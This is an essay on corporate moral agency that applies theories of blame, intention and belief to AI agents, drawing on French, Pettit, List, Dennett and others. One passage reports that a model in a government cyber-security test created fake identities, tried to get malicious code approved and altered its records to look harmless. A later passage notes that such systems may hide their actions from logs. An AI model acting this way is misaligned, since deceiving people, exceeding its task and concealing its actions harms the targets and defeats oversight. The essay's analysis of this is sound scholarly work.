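# Corporate moral agency as a model for responsible AI agents

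## What it means to hold a corporation or an AI system responsible

Corporate moral agency is the thesis that an organization such as a firm can do wrong in its own right, and can deserve blame that is more than shorthand for blaming its directors or staff. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s. Peter French defended it by locating the corporation's agency in the rules that turn employees' acts into company decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who also defend it, set out a general theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They developed their criteria for firms, courts and states. Because a firm is not human and few people think it is conscious, the same criteria can be used to judge an AI system that makes plans and carries them out.

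Pettit's best-known example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. The ship had put to sea with its bow doors open. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close them, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had left the car deck without checking that they were closed, and the captain, who had no indicator light on the bridge, assumed they were. Captains in the fleet had previously asked for such lights, but managers ashore had dismissed the request. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, faulted all three men, but he also concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

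Prosecutors later charged the company with manslaughter, and the trial collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a person senior enough for their mind to count as the company's was personally guilty of the crime. The judge found no such person in the evidence. The company's fault as a whole looked very large, but no single manager's share of it looked large enough for a conviction.

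Pettit concludes that a group can act wrongly even when none of its members does, or none does to the same degree, and that blaming only the members then leaves part of the wrong unaddressed. The ferry case alone does not prove this, because a skeptic can reply that the legal test was too narrow, or that a dozen modest human failings can add up to a catastrophe without any further wrongdoer. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what it would take for a company to be a wrongdoer at all.

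### Causing harm, answering for it and being to blame for it

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit distinguishes several meanings of "responsible." The weakest is causal, as when open doors are responsible for flooding but not to blame for it.

Accountability concerns who must bear the consequences of a harm. Parents may have to pay for a window their teenager broke, even if they brought the child up well and were out of town that day. A shipowner may owe compensation to bereaved families regardless of what anyone on board did or failed to do. A rule, a contract or simply holding an office is enough to make someone accountable in this sense.

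Full responsibility requires more of an agent than accountability does. An agent that is responsible for something is a candidate for blame if the thing is bad and for praise if it is good. The parents of the window-breaker are accountable but not responsible, while the assistant bosun was plausibly both.

Pettit also distinguishes thinking an agent responsible from holding it responsible. A passenger's widow might judge that the captain was fully at fault and still forgive him. She thinks him responsible but does not hold him responsible, because that would require blaming him. Pettit calls an agent "fit to be held responsible" if it meets the conditions that make it a proper target of blame or praise. Whether the captain meets them does not depend on whether the widow or anyone else blames him.

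Accountability may well be enough for securing compensation. A legislature could make owners pay for the harm caused by every ferry and every AI system without deciding who deserved blame. But the families of the Zeebrugge dead wanted more than payment, and a criminal conviction expresses blame in a way that a bill does not. The nature of the corporation or AI system matters when the aim is to blame it as well as to secure payment.

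### Agents, group agents and moral agents

An entity can be a proper target of blame only if it is an agent, meaning that it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue those goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. The definition does not require a biological body or feelings, so animals and robots can meet it too.

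An agent's goals and actions have to fit together with what it detects. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, imagines a thermostat that registers 15 degrees, is set to 25, and responds by aiming for 10. Either the thermostat is broken or no one could make sense of it as pursuing a goal.

A group agent is an organized collective, such as a firm or a state, that is itself an agent over and above its members. Most collections of people are not group agents. Pedestrians on a street, for example, have no significant common goals. List excludes even workers on strike and villagers who jointly provide a public good, because in those cases the individuals are still the ones who act. A company whose directors are in conflict can still be a group agent if outsiders cannot explain what it does without treating it as one.

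A cat stalking a bird has agency of this sort, but it does the bird no wrong. A moral agent is an agent that can judge its options right or wrong and act on those judgments, and only a moral agent is a plausible candidate for blame. List and Pettit spell out this requirement in three conditions, which concern the choice the agent faces, its capacity to judge that choice, and its control over what it does.

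Among AI systems, language-model agents raise the question most sharply. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. In a language-model agent, the model plans and acts through software tools, for instance by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models for dangerous capabilities. The institute was testing the cyber-security skills of Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic. To reach its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless.

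Pettit's distinctions separate the questions of causation, accountability and blame in this episode. The model created the fake identities, so its causal role is not in doubt. The institute that ran the test or the company that built the model could be held accountable, and a contract or a statute could determine which. Neither answer settles whether the model itself is a proper target of blame. Fourie writes that in comparable incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody has attributed the unauthorized actions to any particular agent, whether a company or the developers who set up the tests. If no one can be fully responsible for such an act, although a human who did the same would be, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

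### Legal personality and moral agency

Companies already sue, own property and pay fines in their own names, but this is very weak evidence that they are moral agents. Legal personality is the capacity to bear rights and duties in law, and a legislature can grant it to almost anything. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, the power to create, alter or end rights and duties by one's own acts. A newborn baby, for example, has legal personality and can inherit a house, but lacks the legal agency to sell it.

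Moral agency depends on whether an entity can tell right from wrong and act on the difference, so a legislature cannot grant it. An entity's legal treatment does not always match its moral agency. Enslaved people were moral agents even though slave law denied them the power to own property, make contracts and sue. Admiralty courts have long let claimants sue a ship, which is not a moral agent.

The aftermath of Zeebrugge shows the same separation. In 2007 the British Parliament passed a corporate manslaughter statute that lets a court convict a company for gross failures in how its senior managers organized its work, without first finding one guilty individual at the top. The statute changed what a court could do to such a company without changing what any ferry company could understand or control.

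Fourie distinguishes legal agency from moral agency and applies the distinction to corporations and AI systems. A corporation's legal agency is conventional, but its moral agency is contested. Both are controversial for an individual AI system, and Fourie thinks it unlikely that any present system meets the especially high threshold for moral agency. Under this typology, a state might give an AI system some legal standing without supposing that it is a moral agent. An assessor therefore could not infer from that standing whether the system can deserve blame.

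### Who drew the comparison, and why

The comparison between corporations and AI began in law. In "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property on someone else's behalf, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. He wanted to test the law's idea of a person against a hard case, and corporations were the obvious precedent for a legal person that is not human.

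Migle Laukyte took up the comparison in 2014, using List and Pettit's theory, and wanted recognition for artificial agents themselves. Three years later, Laukyte argued that people accept rights for group agents, which are not human, because these agents meet certain conditions: they are rational, they interact with others, and on that basis one can ascribe responsibility and personhood to them. Laukyte concluded that it would be inconsistent to refuse similar rights to an artificial agent that meets the same conditions. Those rights would be tailored to the agent's abilities and would bring duties with them, so an agent with the right to make a contract would also have the duty to perform it.

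This argument from consistency is only as strong as its explanation of why corporations have rights. A critic can say that legislatures gave companies legal rights because investors and traders found the arrangement useful, not because of the companies' capacities. If so, an AI system could match a firm in every capacity and still have no claim to rights unless granting them served somebody's purposes.

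List wants to guide regulators on systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own in places nobody fully controls, such as driverless cars and some medical, financial and military systems. He uses the theory of group agency as a template for thinking about these systems, and suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence. He tentatively concludes that AI systems might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents and hold limited rights. He therefore argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement that transfers liability to someone else, or both.

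Laukyte and List disagree about whether List and Pettit had the parallel in mind from the start. Laukyte reads them as rejecting it, since they contrast a simple robot with the full agency of groups. List points out that the robot is their book's motivating example of an agent. Both can be right, because the robot, a small machine that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table, shows how little agency requires but is far too simple to be a moral agent.

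The comparison with corporations can also count against holding AI systems responsible. In a 2019 article that List cites, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä treat robots and collectives together and conclude that neither can be morally responsible. A reader who finds it absurd to blame corporations will take the similarity as another reason to find it absurd to blame machines.

### A bill for companies run by AI

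Something close to Solum's thought experiment came before Argentina's Senate in May 2026, when President Javier Milei sent it a bill that would create a corporate category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Reports of the original text conflict. Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that these "non-human corporations" would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, whereas iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the text did not call for a responsible human. Either way, the government gave ground on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that a natural or legal person would have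 to answer for every automated company. She wanted the company's administrative body to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also records. A legal person can be another company, so the responsible party might itself be a corporation. The final wording was then still open, and in late September the bill remained in committee, with foreign specialists warning against legal personality for autonomous AI, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026).

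The senators are arguing about accountability, which they can settle by a vote, but a vote cannot determine whether the software running such a company would be fit to be held responsible.

### The order of the questions

Someone who has to judge that about a particular system can take the criteria in sequence, since the later ones mostly presuppose the earlier.

1. Is there a single entity here that makes decisions, and where does it begin and end? In a firm one looks to the chart of roles and the rules for deciding. In an AI system the candidates include the model, the software around it and the particular copy that is running.
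2. Does this entity have beliefs and goals, or do people merely find it convenient to talk as if it had?
3. Is the agency its own, or does it only carry out the intentions of its members, designers or users?
4. Does it face morally significant choices, and does it have the judgment and the control that List and Pettit require?
5. Does it recognize reasons, and act differently when the reasons are different?
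6. Must a responsible agent be capable of emotions such as guilt, and if so, is this one?
7. Is the agent that would now receive the blame the same one that acted?

If the answer to an early question is clearly "no", there is no need to inquire further into the system's own responsibility, but who is accountable remains open. Clear answers may be rare because several of these capacities come in degrees, and a system may have them for one kind of task but not another.

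Some questions remain after deciding whether a corporation or an AI system is fit to be held responsible. People sometimes hold a child responsible a little before the child is fit for it, hoping that this will help the child become so, and it is an open question whether the same approach would work on a company or a machine. Another question is what punishment could amount to for an entity that cannot suffer. The public will blame corporations and robots, or decline to, whatever philosophers conclude, so an assessor also needs to know how people react. Whether or not the system is judged responsible, somebody has to make sure that the people who built, sold and deployed it still answer for their part.

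## Finding the agent in a corporation's decision structure

Before anyone can judge whether a company deserves blame, they have to say what the company is, as distinct from the people who work there. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), Peter French looked for the answer in the company's rules for making decisions. An assessor of an AI system can also start with written rules, because its developers and operators document much of how it is supposed to work.

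### French's argument

Like Pettit, French distinguishes moral responsibility from merely causing an event. He thinks it makes sense to hold somebody responsible only if they caused the event by acting intentionally. A corporation can therefore be responsible only if it acts intentionally itself, and its intention cannot simply be that of some identifiable person or group inside it.

French finds this intention in the company's internal decision structure, which has two parts. A chart sets out the posts in the company and who ranks above whom. Recognition rules determine when an act by people in those posts counts as the company's decision. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as requiring a majority vote, and others concern policy, meaning the company's settled aims and basic beliefs. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on French's article, compares the chart to the pieces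 in chess and the rules to the moves each piece may make, with the game being more than the moves of any one piece.

The structure matters because a single event can have several true descriptions. When a woman at an auction raises her hand, she also bids $500, because the rules of the auction make the gesture count as a bid. French thinks a company's structure similarly allows an observer to redescribe "the executives voted yes" as "the company decided to buy." If the decision also carries out established policy, the company acted for a reason of its own, even if the executives' private motives were different. French analyzes this reason as a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief.

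French concludes that corporations are "full-fledged moral persons," as literally as human beings are. As Axeman (1990) points out in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, French reaches this conclusion by treating intentional agency as sufficient for being a moral person.

He also relies on more indirect evidence. Garrett (1989) attributes to French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane the thesis that a corporation's moral responsibility sometimes cannot, even in principle, be redistributed to the individuals involved. If Pettit is right about the Zeebrugge disaster, it would be such a case.

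### A board decides on layoffs

*A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) defends French with an ordinary example. A company's profits and cash flow fall below budget. The directors learn this at a formal meeting and order an investigation, which usually involves the financial director and the directors who run operations. The report recommends laying off some workers so the company can buy a new machine. The company negotiates with the employees, perhaps with union officials present, and a revised proposal goes back to the board. The directors consider the company's reputation, the morale of the remaining staff and the need for retraining. They then vote for the layoffs and the machine, and the minutes record the result.

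The chart determines who may order the investigation and who may vote. The procedural rules make a majority vote at a proper meeting the company's decision, and the policy of restoring profitability supplies its reason. Suppose one director voted yes to get rid of a rival in the affected department, and another voted no. The company has still decided on the layoffs, and its reason is still to restore profitability, not the first director's rivalry. If the same directors had agreed on the layoffs over dinner instead of at a meeting, the company would not yet have decided on them.

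Axeman replies that such descriptions are only metaphorical, because human directors make the intentional decisions on the company's behalf. She also complains that French took his account of intentional action from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who gave no sign that anything but a human being could be an intentional agent. Davidson's silence settles little, but the redescription does raise a real problem. The woman at the auction is the same agent whether we say she raised her hand or made a bid, but redescribing the directors' decision as the company's replaces one agent with another. French therefore needs a further reason to believe that the company is an agent, because the rule that allows the redescription is not enough on its own.

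### Crowds and companies

French also has to explain why a company qualifies as a moral agent and a lynch mob does not. He calls a mob an aggregate, a collection of people that becomes a different collection whenever its membership changes. A conglomerate is an organization, such as a club, army, university or corporation, that can remain the same while members come and go. Blaming a mob is shorthand for blaming each person in it, but a conglomerate can be blamed without blaming anyone in particular. French adds that all conglomerates, and no aggregates, have internal organization with decision procedures, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give some members power over others.

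Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (1990), argues that aggregates and corporations differ only in the degree to which they have these features. One of French's aggregates is the group of neighbors who, according to newspapers, watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and did nothing. Pfeiffer imagines that a woman on the second floor took her cue from the calm of a man on the third, and that everyone would have run to help if the strong man on the top floor had shouted. The neighbors would then have had a rudimentary decision procedure, and an apartment manager with power over leases could have enforced standards of conduct among them. Conversely, a corporation in chaos, whose staff ignore every procedure, may lack all three features and still be a corporation.

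The details about the neighbors are conjecture, but the example shows that a group can easily have some of each feature. A defender of French could accept this and say that firms are clear cases and mobs are not. Pfeiffer answers that even firms are not clear cases, because whether a company stays the same through a large change of staff depends partly on why one is asking. He still allows that corporations may be moral persons and that French's three features may be the right criteria, but he thinks they establish degrees of responsibility rather than two separate classes.

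De Haan's more recent attempt to draw the line, in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* (2023), relies on procedure instead of membership. He observes that members of an organized group commit themselves to a way of making decisions, whereas members of a riot mob or a protest movement unite around a goal. A company can therefore use its procedure to replace one goal with another. De Haan argues that a moral agent must be able to revise its goals when it learns something new, and that no other agent may have the power to dictate those revisions at will. He thinks unorganized groups necessarily lack protection from such control. He accepts that this protection comes in degrees, so his test still needs a threshold, but it at least measures something relevant to whether it is fair to demand anything of the group.

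### Three objections to the structure

In *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*, John Danley objected to French's view that formal structures do not show how companies really make decisions. Replacing the official chart with an accurate account of who persuades whom would not help, since that account would no longer provide a standard for separating the company's acts from things people merely do at work. Danley added that if the charter and the official rules define what counts as a corporate act, a corporation can never act illegally, because a charter authorizes only lawful business.

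Schäckermann concedes that formal decisions are relatively rare. A production manager may, without any meeting or vote, tell a supervisor to skip maintenance on a machine to meet a target. Schäckermann argues that the company is as responsible for this as for a board decision, because its structure also includes budget forecasts, control reports, codes of ethics and whistle-blowing procedures that exist to catch such orders.

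This explains why the company should answer for failing to stop the manager, but failing to prevent something is different from intending it, and French's argument depends on intention. A defender could do better by counting whatever the company regularly rewards as policy. If managers who skip maintenance win promotion year after year, the company's policy is to put output before safety, whatever is written in its manual. An assessor would then have to study what the company does as well as its written policies.

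Manuel Velasquez denies that an act can belong to a corporation. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), he argues that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention to do it and carries it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A corporation has no mind to form intentions and no body to move, so its acts originate in the people who plan them and carry them out. Velasquez states this principle for deliberate acts and sets aside negligence and omissions, so it does not immediately settle a case of neglect like Zeebrugge.

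French has replied to such critics that the concept of a moral person is logically independent of the concept of a human being. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a body, since having a body seems to be part of how humans act rather than a requirement for responsibility. It does not answer the demand for a mind, because something non-human could still need a mind to be responsible.

Even if French is right that corporations have intentions, Thomas Donaldson objects that this does not make them moral agents, since a cat can have intentions too. He therefore also asks whether a corporation can use moral reasons in making decisions, and whether it can control its policies and rules as well as its actions. French's defenders can point to companies that do both. Schäckermann's board weighed the effects of layoffs on employees, and boards do amend company rules. But defenders have to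 show this for each company, and the existence of a decision structure is not enough to show it. John Ladd doubted that any company could meet both conditions. On Axeman's account of his view, a corporation is an amoral organization that selects effective means to its economic goals.

### The same search in a language-model agent

Suppose a retailer uses a language-model agent to reorder stock. The retailer instructs the model to keep the shelves full and to prefer reliable suppliers. These standing instructions form the system prompt, which the model receives at the start of its work. Permissions determine which tools the model can use and let it spend up to $5,000 on an order. A manager must approve larger orders. A memory file contains notes from earlier work, such as which suppliers delivered late. The model uses all of this and the day's sales figures to write an order, which the surrounding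 software sends.

Most parts of French's corporate decision structure have counterparts in an AI agent's setup. The permissions resemble the chart of roles, the approval step is a procedural rule, the system prompt contains policy, and the memory file serves partly as minutes. The model is harder to place because it alone does work that a firm would divide among many employees.

Danley's complaint about charts applies to some of these parts more than others. Software enforces the permissions, so the model cannot place a $6,000 order by ignoring the rule, as an employee might. The system prompt is more like a policy manual, which the model might not follow. Operators can also log each step, which gives them a fuller record of how a decision was made than most companies have. But the log needs protection, since an AI system may try to hide its actions, as Mythos 5 did in the security test.

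The model on its own is a poor candidate for the agent, though it is the most tempting of the parts. The same model can run in thousands of places at once, reordering stock in one and summarizing contracts in another. It may have the same habits in all of them, but it has the goal of filling these shelves only when somebody gives it that task, and it cannot order anything without tools. The prompt, the permissions and the memory file are text and settings, which do nothing until a model uses them.

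The best candidate for the agent is the running combination of model, instructions, memory and tools. It takes in information about stock and acts on it to reach a goal, so it at least appears to fit the definition of an agent. French similarly identifies the corporation with the staff working within the structure, rather than with the staff or the organization chart alone.

The boundary of this combination is less clear, since two copies of the model might share one memory file, or one copy might hand part of its task to another. If the manager examines each large order on its merits, the decision is better described as the retailer's, with the AI system contributing to it, but if she approves everything unread, the AI system is in practice deciding alone. The retailer might also adopt a rule that any order the system sends counts as the retailer's own. Under French's theory, the order would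 then be a corporate act even though no employee had decided on it, and the retailer could be an agent of the act whether or not the AI system was one too.

Some philosophers would reject any boundary that an assessor has to draw. Fourie describes the enactivist view, which bases agency on the organization of living things. On this view, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current large language models are not agents. Corporations would probably fail too. They hire and dismiss people and amend their own rules, but they are not organisms, and founders and lawmakers set their original boundaries. Anyone who accepts French's account of corporations therefore cannot use this test to exclude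 only AI systems.

De Haan's requirement separates the two more sharply. He imagines a man, John, with a device in his brain that lets a neuroscientist block any change in his intentions. John understands right and wrong, but de Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold him to moral duties even when the neuroscientist chooses not to interfere. The retailer has comparable power over its reordering agent because it can rewrite the agent's system prompt at any time. Shareholders can redirect a company too, but they normally do so through votes and appointments that are part of the company's own procedure. The reordering agent has no such procedure for the retailer to follow. It could still be an agent, but by de Haan's test it would not be a moral agent.

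An AI system meets Velasquez's test better than a corporation does in one respect. When a company acts, some person has to sign the contract or turn the valve, and that person could refuse. No person has to act between the model's output and the stock order, so Velasquez could not attribute the act to the people who carry it out, as he does with companies. He could still deny that the system has a mind that can form intentions, and he could trace the act back to the people who designed and deployed it. Danley likewise recommended directing moral concern at a corporation's designers and operators, because he thought a corporation was more like a machine than an organism.

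A written decision structure is not enough to identify a responsible agent. An older stock program that orders 50 boxes whenever fewer than 20 remain could have the same spending limit, approval step and log as a language-model agent, yet nobody would look for a responsible agent in it. French could take judgment for granted because the people who fill a company's posts already understand what they are deciding. In an AI system, there may be no judgment for the structure to organize, so finding the structure shows only that somebody designed the system.

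Better evidence comes from what the system does in situations its instructions don't cover. Fourie treats the fake identities that Mythos 5 created as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its assigned one. Reading the assigned goal would not have revealed them. If only authorized acts counted as the system's own, the fake identities could not be attributed to any agent in the system. Danley raises the same problem for corporations, which could never break the law if only their authorized acts counted as theirs. An assessor has to look at the system's unplanned behavior and decide whether beliefs and intentions best explain it.

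## Deciding whether the entity has beliefs and intentions

People often predict what a company will do by assuming it has beliefs and goals, and they talk about AI systems the same way. Some philosophers think that if such predictions succeed widely enough, the company or system really does have beliefs. Others think the success is only evidence of beliefs, or shows only that this way of talking is convenient.

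### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means using the laws of physics and what a thing is made of, as when a cook foresees what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that a thing works as its makers intended. Someone who sees an alarm clock set for seven can expect it to ring then, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

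Someone who takes the intentional stance toward an entity treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will pursue those wants in light of those beliefs. In a typical chess position, a computer has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest, even if she knows nothing about its program.

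Dennett claims that anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in large volume from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be successfully interpretable as having them. In a later wording that List quotes, an intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The word "usefully" rules out a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it wants to be at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there, but we already knew it would stay put.

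Dennett argues that although anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, whether it would work is an objective fact. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, which might suggest that people attribute beliefs only because they can't do the same. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict each movement without noticing what these ways of placing the order have in common. By the same reasoning, being able to calculate every number inside a language model would not show that it has no beliefs.

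### Companies as believers

In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), Deborah Tollefsen applies interpretivism to organizations. In one of her examples, one can predict that the Ford Motor Company will discount its large vehicles if gas prices rise, because it will believe that people are less likely to buy them and it wants to avoid losing money on them. In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which is a locus of authority and responsibility, and she argues that organizations have one. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argues that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that ascribe attitudes to a whole group.

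A skeptic can reply that the prediction is really about Ford's executives, and that ascribing beliefs to Ford adds nothing once we know what they believe and want. Dennett's point about the stockbroker suggests an answer, which is that the prediction would probably hold even if Ford replaced all its executives, and most people who make it could not name one. This answer is stronger if a company's attitudes can differ from those of everyone in it, as some voting procedures allow.

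*Explaining collective agency* criticizes interpretivists who treat an organization as a black box, and defends a version of interpretivism that examines the organization's internal workings. An assessor has a practical reason to examine them too, because a front company and an independent company might sign similar contracts for years, even though an outside owner dictates everything the front company does.

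Other critics regard a group's attitudes as useful fictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* explains that, on this view, "the Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low" is strictly speaking false. One reply is that we hold organizations responsible, for example in lawsuits against tobacco companies, which seems to presuppose that they literally have intentional states. But this reply assumes that we are justified in holding them responsible, so it is circular for anyone asking whether we are.

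A more modest objection is that groups accept claims without believing them. The philosophers Wray and Meijers argue that belief responds only to evidence, whereas a group adopts its views partly to suit its goals. A company might treat a product as safe on its lawyers' advice and behave just as it would if it believed this. That makes it hard to infer beliefs from behavior, but it may matter little for blame. A company that sells a dangerous product because it has accepted, for business reasons, that the product is safe seems no less blameworthy than one that believes it is safe.

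### List's argument from explanation

List accepts that interpretability is good evidence of agency but denies that it constitutes agency. He holds that an agent must actually have representations and goals and act on them, however easy or hard it is to interpret. Suppose a hidden operator steers a shop robot by remote control. Customers could predict the robot's movements very well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but the states that explain the movements belong to the operator. List's realism correctly implies that the robot is not the agent, whereas an interpretivist needs a further rule about whose behavior the customers are predicting.

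List's case for believing in group agents runs as follows.

1. We cannot make sense of the behavior of certain organized groups without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behavior, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.
3. We therefore have a provisional justification for assuming that these groups really are agents.

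List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and a profit-maximizing firm may fit that model better than any human does. Scholars of international relations similarly modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The second premise comes from a general principle that our best scientific theories should guide our views about what exists. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which gives us reason to think both are real. The justification is provisional because scientists may revise the theory and there may be special reasons to doubt it.

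How plausible the second premise is depends on what "have to" means. Dennett remarks that even the cleverest engineers find it practically impossible to think clearly about complex computer systems without describing them as wanting and trying. If this difficulty is only a limitation of human engineers, it is weak evidence that the systems want anything. The premise is much more plausible if "have to" means that any explanation without beliefs and desires would leave out a real pattern, as the Martians' physics did.

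Scientists sometimes rely on assumptions they know to be false. An economist may need to assume that buyers have perfect information to get a workable model of a market, without concluding that they do. List can answer that we have special reasons to doubt this assumption, which his word "provisional" allows for. His premise survives, but an assessor who relies on it also has to look for independent signs of the property. These are easy to find in a company, since forecasts and budgets record what it expects and what it is trying to achieve. In an AI system, the assessor has to look for them in the model's internal activity.

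### The case for ascribing beliefs to language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretivism to cases in which a model uses a new name to refer to something new. They argue that ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains this more easily than describing its implementation does. They conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretivism should become more confident that language models have these states.

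Language-model agents provide more behavior to interpret. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that Park and colleagues built, including one whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An observer who knows this can expect the agent to invite others and choose a time and place, though nobody has listed those steps for it. *AI Wellbeing* stresses that the agent's whole set of dispositions counts, so one successful party would not be enough to show that it has beliefs and intentions.

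Cappelen and Dever (2025) take a bolder position in *Going Whole Hog*, holding that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that a system with such abilities also has the beliefs and desires that go with them.

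Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to skeptics. Some argue that a language model is just autocomplete, and Cappelen and Dever answer that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars. Others point to a model's bizarre mistakes, but children make bizarre mistakes too, and nobody doubts that they have minds. These replies work against bad objections, but they don't establish the everyday observations themselves. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, and if so, those judgments are a risky starting point.

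Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, proceed more cautiously by separating a model's representations from its dispositions to act. Their main example of representation is an experiment that provides the kind of evidence List's realism calls for. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second, simpler program to tell from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also played equally well in a quarter of the game that its training had left out, so it was not just repeating games it had memorized.

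Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for desires less clear. They cite a study in which Mei and colleagues had models play the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. After playing as the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while ChatGPT-4's offers did not change. ChatGPT-3 may have learned to see the other player's side, or it may have been continuing the pattern of the earlier text. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behavior suggests planning, and they see striking new evidence in agents that carry out long tasks with tools. They still leave open whether models pursue goals stably enough to have beliefs and desires.

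### The case that a model's meaning is borrowed

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that any such behavior could be enough. His argument depends on intentionality, which in philosophy means that a state is about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard," her thought is about the dog, and it means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who design and use it. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas the woman would have made a mistake if there were no dog.

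Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent to make commitments, which it can do only if it has intrinsic intentionality and can regard its actions as its own. He thinks language models lack both. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system then picks one, often with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because random selection does not make anyone the author of the result. He adds that a model may state that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

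Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this does little to show that a model makes no choices. Operators can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and doing so would hardly change whether the model makes choices. If a model chooses at all, it does so in the process that produces the probabilities. Keshet regards that process as statistical pattern-matching, and Cappelen and Dever would ask why it could not also be thinking. The Othello experiment supports them at least on representation, since learning to predict moves led the model to keep track of the board. Keshet also bases much of his case on training to predict the next token, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, developers usually add a phase in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers and the training favors the higher-rated ones.

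He replies to Dennett that the intentional stance is useful for prediction but does not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself. Dennett would reject this contrast. He thinks a thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because of its connection to that boiler, and that a person's belief about the boiler differs only in having vastly more such connections. Experiments on language models will not resolve this disagreement, because it is also about what belief is in people.

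Corporations are a difficult case for Keshet's test. The minutes of a board meeting, like a thermometer reading, mean something only to people. But a company's members understand the minutes and use them to decide what it does next, so the company might have intrinsic intentionality through them. The people who wrote a language model's training text also understood it, but they take no part in the model's decisions. Anyone who thinks understanding has to come from a mind somewhere in the system can therefore accept corporate agents and reject artificial ones. However, this view makes corporate agency depend on the members' minds, which List and Pettit wanted to distinguish it from.

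A related dispute is whether a model's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences have no literal meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* allows that they have meaning, but only through the intentions behind the model's design. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that whether a model has beliefs is a separate question. Someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them.

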